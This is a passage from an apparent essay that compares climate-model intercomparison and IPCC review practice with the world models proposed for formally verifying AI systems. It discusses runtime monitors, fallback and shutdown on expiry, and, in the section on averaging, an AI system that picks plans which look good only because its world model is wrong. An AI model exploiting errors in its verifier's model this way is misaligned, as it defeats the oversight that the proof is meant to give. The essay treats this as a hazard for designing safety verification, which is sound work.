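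Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. The programme calls for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and for monitors that compare a running system's observations with its world model's predictions.

### AI weather and climate models as a trial run

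No one appears to have organised an intercomparison of world models built for verification. The closest existing example is the comparison of AI weather and climate models, which mostly learn from past data how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, organised under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Model Intercomparison Project, which copies AMIP, the atmosphere-only experiment described earlier.

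| | WP-MIP | AIMIP |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten-day global weather forecasts | The atmosphere from 1978 to 2024, given observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice |
| Models | 10 physics-based, 6 AI and 3 hybrid | 8 with AI components, compared with one physics-based model |
| Main test | 122 forecasts that start in 2024 | 2015–2024, after training on 1979–2014 |
| Further test | Every model starts from the same weather data | Sea surface 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere |

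In WP-MIP, most AI models matched or beat the best physics-based model on the usual error score for temperature. A Chinese model had the smallest errors after day seven, but it did so by smoothing out weather it couldn't predict. The score penalises a forecast twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, once for the storm that didn't happen and once for the one it missed, but only once for leaving the storm out. Developers had trained the AI models to minimise this same kind of error. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) points out that a score used in training can shape the model it is later used to evaluate.

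Most of the AIMIP models reproduced the average climate better than the physics-based model, though they were trained on the data used to judge them. They did much worse in unfamiliar conditions. When physics-based models are run with a warmer sea surface, the land warms even more than the sea. With the same change, three of the eight AI models simulated cooling over land. No observations exist for these conditions, but the cooling is physically implausible.

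A model can match the past for the wrong reason. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined a wind high above the equator that reverses direction every year or so. One model's correlation with these reversals was 0.98 up to 2014, when its training data ended, and −0.1 after that.

Baxter and colleagues also tested ACE2, a model that receives CO2 as an input and reproduces past warming over land. When they held CO2 constant but let the sea warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. Physics-based models keep about two-thirds of the warming in a similar test. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) discusses a version of ACE2 without CO2 as an input, which failed to learn the warming trend from sea temperatures. A verifier has to use a world model to predict what would happen if the AI system did something new, and the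 prediction may be wrong if the model has learned a coincidence instead of a cause.

### What would carry over

Few of the procedures used for climate models have been proposed unchanged for world models used to verify AI. The last column separates published practice and proposals from inferences based on experience with climate models.

| Climate procedure | Form for world models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
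| Common experiments | Every model receives the same starting state and the same AI actions | WP-MIP and AIMIP use common tests for weather and climate. Extending them to verification is an inference |
| Disclosure of tuning | A record of training data, settings, abandoned versions and later edits | AIMIP requires part of this. The rest is an inference |
| Family trees | A record of shared code, training data and AI tools | Inference |
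| Perfect-model tests | One model plays reality, and engineers verify the AI system in the others | Inference |
| Answered review comments | Published objections, which the verifier checks as rival models | Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann propose expert audits. Public replies and rival models are an inference |
| Calibrated language | Separate statements of the proved probability and of the evidence for the model | Both also want models to represent uncertainty. The separate ratings are an inference |

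**Common experiments** have the best evidence behind them. Running the AI models with a warmer sea revealed faults that comparing average past climates would have missed. Organisers could test every world model of a power grid on the same heatwave or cyberattack, preferably one unlike anything in the training data. They would have to keep renewing the tests as models are trained on newer data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 for their tests because many AI models had been trained on data up to 2022, but they expect updated models to have been trained on 2024 data as well.

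AIMIP expects developers to document their training, including how they chose settings and the final version, and to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. One group disclosed that its training data ran until June 2016, so readers know that its model was trained on 18 months of the test period.

A world model's weights mean little to a reader, whereas a climate model's parameters usually stand for something physical. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repair trained models directly. One version of Google's NeuralGCM broke down after about four months of simulated time. Halving six columns of weights and correcting air pressure kept it running for 5 to 11 years. In another model, only 12 of the team's 41 advance predictions about the effects of such edits were correct.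 Developers should therefore disclose any edits to a world model, but reviewers would still need to test the edited version.

WP-MIP's results suggest that family trees should cover training data as well as code. Five of the six AI models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and three of those five follow the same published design. Most of the AI forecasts grew too cold over the ten days, but the German model, the only one trained on other data, did not have this problem. One exception is weak evidence, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say only that the training data may be responsible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as computer programs, in which case two teams that use the same language model might also get the same mistake.

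In a **perfect-model test**, engineers would set one world model aside, prove the AI system safe in the others, and then run it in the omitted model. They would repeat this with each model in turn. Climate scientists have used such tests to detect overconfident weights on the models in an ensemble. A failure can show that the set of world models is too narrow, but passing every test doesn't show that failures are rare. If an AI system passed all the tests with 20 models, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, even if the models were independent.

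**Answered review comments** could work better for world models than they do for the IPCC. Reviewers questioned the claim about Himalayan glaciers, but the authors were free to leave it in. If a reviewer of a formal world model thinks a pipe may corrode faster than assumed, the reviewer can write the faster rate into a rival model. The developers would then have to refute that rate with evidence or prove the AI system safe in both models. This rule would need limits, because a hostile reviewer could submit thousands of absurd models.

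The IPCC's calibrated language is too coarse for this purpose, since even "virtually certain" allows an error in one case in 100. The IPCC's distinction between probability and confidence is more useful. A certificate could state that the chance of an overload is below one in a million according to the model, and separately rate the evidence that the model is right. Ammann wants world models to represent both probabilities and uncertainties to which no one can assign a probability.

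### Safe on average is not enough

An average of climate models is usually a better estimate than a single model, but a safety proof needs something else. Suppose an AI system controls a chemical reactor that must stay below 100 °C, and three credible models predict the peak temperature under its plan:

| Model | Predicted peak | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 °C | Yes |
| B | 85 °C | Yes |
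| C | 105 °C | No |
| Average | 90 °C | Yes |

The plan passes when the models' predictions are averaged, but the reactor overheats if model C is right. A verifier must reject the plan unless someone can show that model C is wrong.

Averaging the probability of harm is better than averaging the temperature. With equal weights, the plan has a one-in-three chance of causing harm, which no regulator would accept. Dalrymple and colleagues allow proofs based on a probability distribution over models. But if the limit on the probability of harm were one in 10,000, approving the plan would require justifying a weight below one in 10,000 for model C. Climate scientists can't set weights nearly that precisely, as the earlier example of two near-copies showed.

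If a plan has to be safe in every credible model, one bad model can block a useful system. Somebody must therefore decide which models are credible, as climate scientists did with the high-sensitivity models. The ice-age test of CESM2 is a good precedent because it gave a physical reason to distrust the model, which a vote among models would not have done.

An AI system can also search for plans that look good only because the model is wrong, which is a problem climate modellers don't have. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has this fault. A system that examines 50,000 random plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one faulty plan, and will choose it if the error makes it look best. A model's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the plans an AI system selects. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger for safety specifications, and the same reasoning applies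 to world models.

### How small the error must be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model errors. Suppose that the chance of the model going wrong at any step, if it has been right until then, is at most $\varepsilon$. If the proof covers $n$ steps, then

$$P(\text{the specification holds}) \geq (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error chance of one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, this gives

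$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The proof guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second. The system may well be safer, because many model errors are harmless. To guarantee 99% over the same period, $\varepsilon$ must be about one in a million.

Engineers would need to test about three million independent steps without an error to establish that figure with 95% confidence. This could be possible for a world model of a machine with fast sensors, but not for one that predicts how an economy responds to a new policy. The tests must also resemble the conditions of use, including the unusual actions that the AI system might choose.

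Agreement between models can't supply $\varepsilon$, because two models can agree perfectly however large their shared error is. If two models each err in one step in 100, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one step in 10,000. But if half of their errors come from a shared source, both are wrong in about one step in 200, which is 50 times as often.

The AIMIP models show that agreement can be misleading. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with five physics-based models. Under familiar conditions, the variance between the AI models' monthly land temperatures was a third of that between the physics-based models (0.73 against 2.18 °C²), presumably because the AI models had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. In runs with the sea 2 °C warmer, the variance between the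 AI models roughly doubled, which indicates that their close agreement had come partly from shared training data.

Over longer periods, the AI models disagree more than physics-based ones. Baxter and colleagues found that the AIMIP models' land temperature trends for 1981–2014 ranged from 0.28 °C of cooling to 1.18 °C of warming. The physics-based models ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 °C of warming, and the ERA5 figure is 0.96 °C. The spread between models thus depends on what researchers measure, which is another reason not to treat it as an error rate.

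### People, speed and secrecy

A climate model that represents clouds poorly still has to conserve energy and mass, which limits how wrong it can be. No comparable law governs how people respond to an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier can then check that the system is safe under all of them.

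Choosing the set is difficult. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 50 km/h and needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If the model allows any pedestrian to step out at 2 metres per second, the car must slow down for everyone within 5 metres of its path, which could mean nearly all the time on a city street. If the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the proof doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

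AI also changes much faster than a review on the IPCC's schedule could assess it. ARIA replaced a central part of its programme after less than two years, well within one IPCC cycle. A safety certificate would therefore have to cover one version of a system for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode at the end of a set period unless engineers have verified it again. Automatic checks like those planned for CMIP7 could help with repeated verification, but expert review would remain slow.

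Developers may withhold world models to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Ammann wants cryptographic methods that would let outsiders check a proof without seeing sensitive information. These could show that the proof is correct and belongs to the system in question, but not that a hidden world model is realistic, because reviewers can't object to an assumption they don't know about. Judging from how other industries protect their designs, regulators could appoint reviewers with confidential access, but the public could then no longer judge the developers' replies to those reviewers.

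### Certifying a model or assessing a field

AI already has two bodies that resemble the IPCC in some ways. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments nominate advisers, but the authors decide what the report says, without line-by-line government approval. In 2025 its authors began publishing short updates between the main editions, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025, which has 40 members and must report every year.

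Both bodies assess a field without certifying any model. The IPCC, likewise, can conclude that warming is "very likely" to fall within some range without approving any of the models behind the estimate. A certifier has to decide whether a particular world model is adequate for a particular AI system in a particular place, and has to answer for that decision if the system causes harm. This is closer to what aviation and medical regulators do.

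An assessment body could help certifiers by reviewing, for example, what researchers know about the failures of power-grid models. But it should not decide by consensus what a world model contains, because consensus has not kept omissions out of IPCC summaries, and an omitted process is one of the most dangerous faults a world model can have.

### Can any world model be good enough?

The critic Andrew Dickson objects that proofs about a simplified model are not guarantees about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, quotes his example of the Perseverance lander on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its software followed its design, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program.

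A model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might give only an upper limit of 50 °C for a temperature. If the real temperature always stays below that limit, a proof based on it holds, even though the model never predicts the actual value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Because it is deliberately cautious, it rules out some harmless actions. A screening rule that blocked every virus able to enter human cells, for instance, would also block some useful gene therapies.

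This answers the complaint that models are inexact, but someone still has to know that reality lies within the limits. The range of existing models is an unreliable guide to where those limits should be. All but one of the 495 simulations of the tropical Pacific described earlier fell short of the average observed trend, so limits drawn from a smaller set of them would very probably have excluded it.

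The computer scientist Tom Dietterich makes the related objection that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Defenders of the approach would add a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still recover the situation over the next few steps.

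Short proofs are easier, but the risk still adds up over thousands of them if the monitor misses some errors. The arrangement suits a power grid, which human operators may be able to return to manual control. It doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a dangerous organism.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because such a system needs to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where no auditor can read it. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

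Dickson doubts that proofs will do much about the most serious risks. The reply concedes that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It predicts better results for power grids, supply chains and software, and argues that securing these would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could cause. The best evidence so far comes from software. Ammann reports that components with formal proofs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those proofs covered the software's behavior and did not require a model of the weather or the crew.
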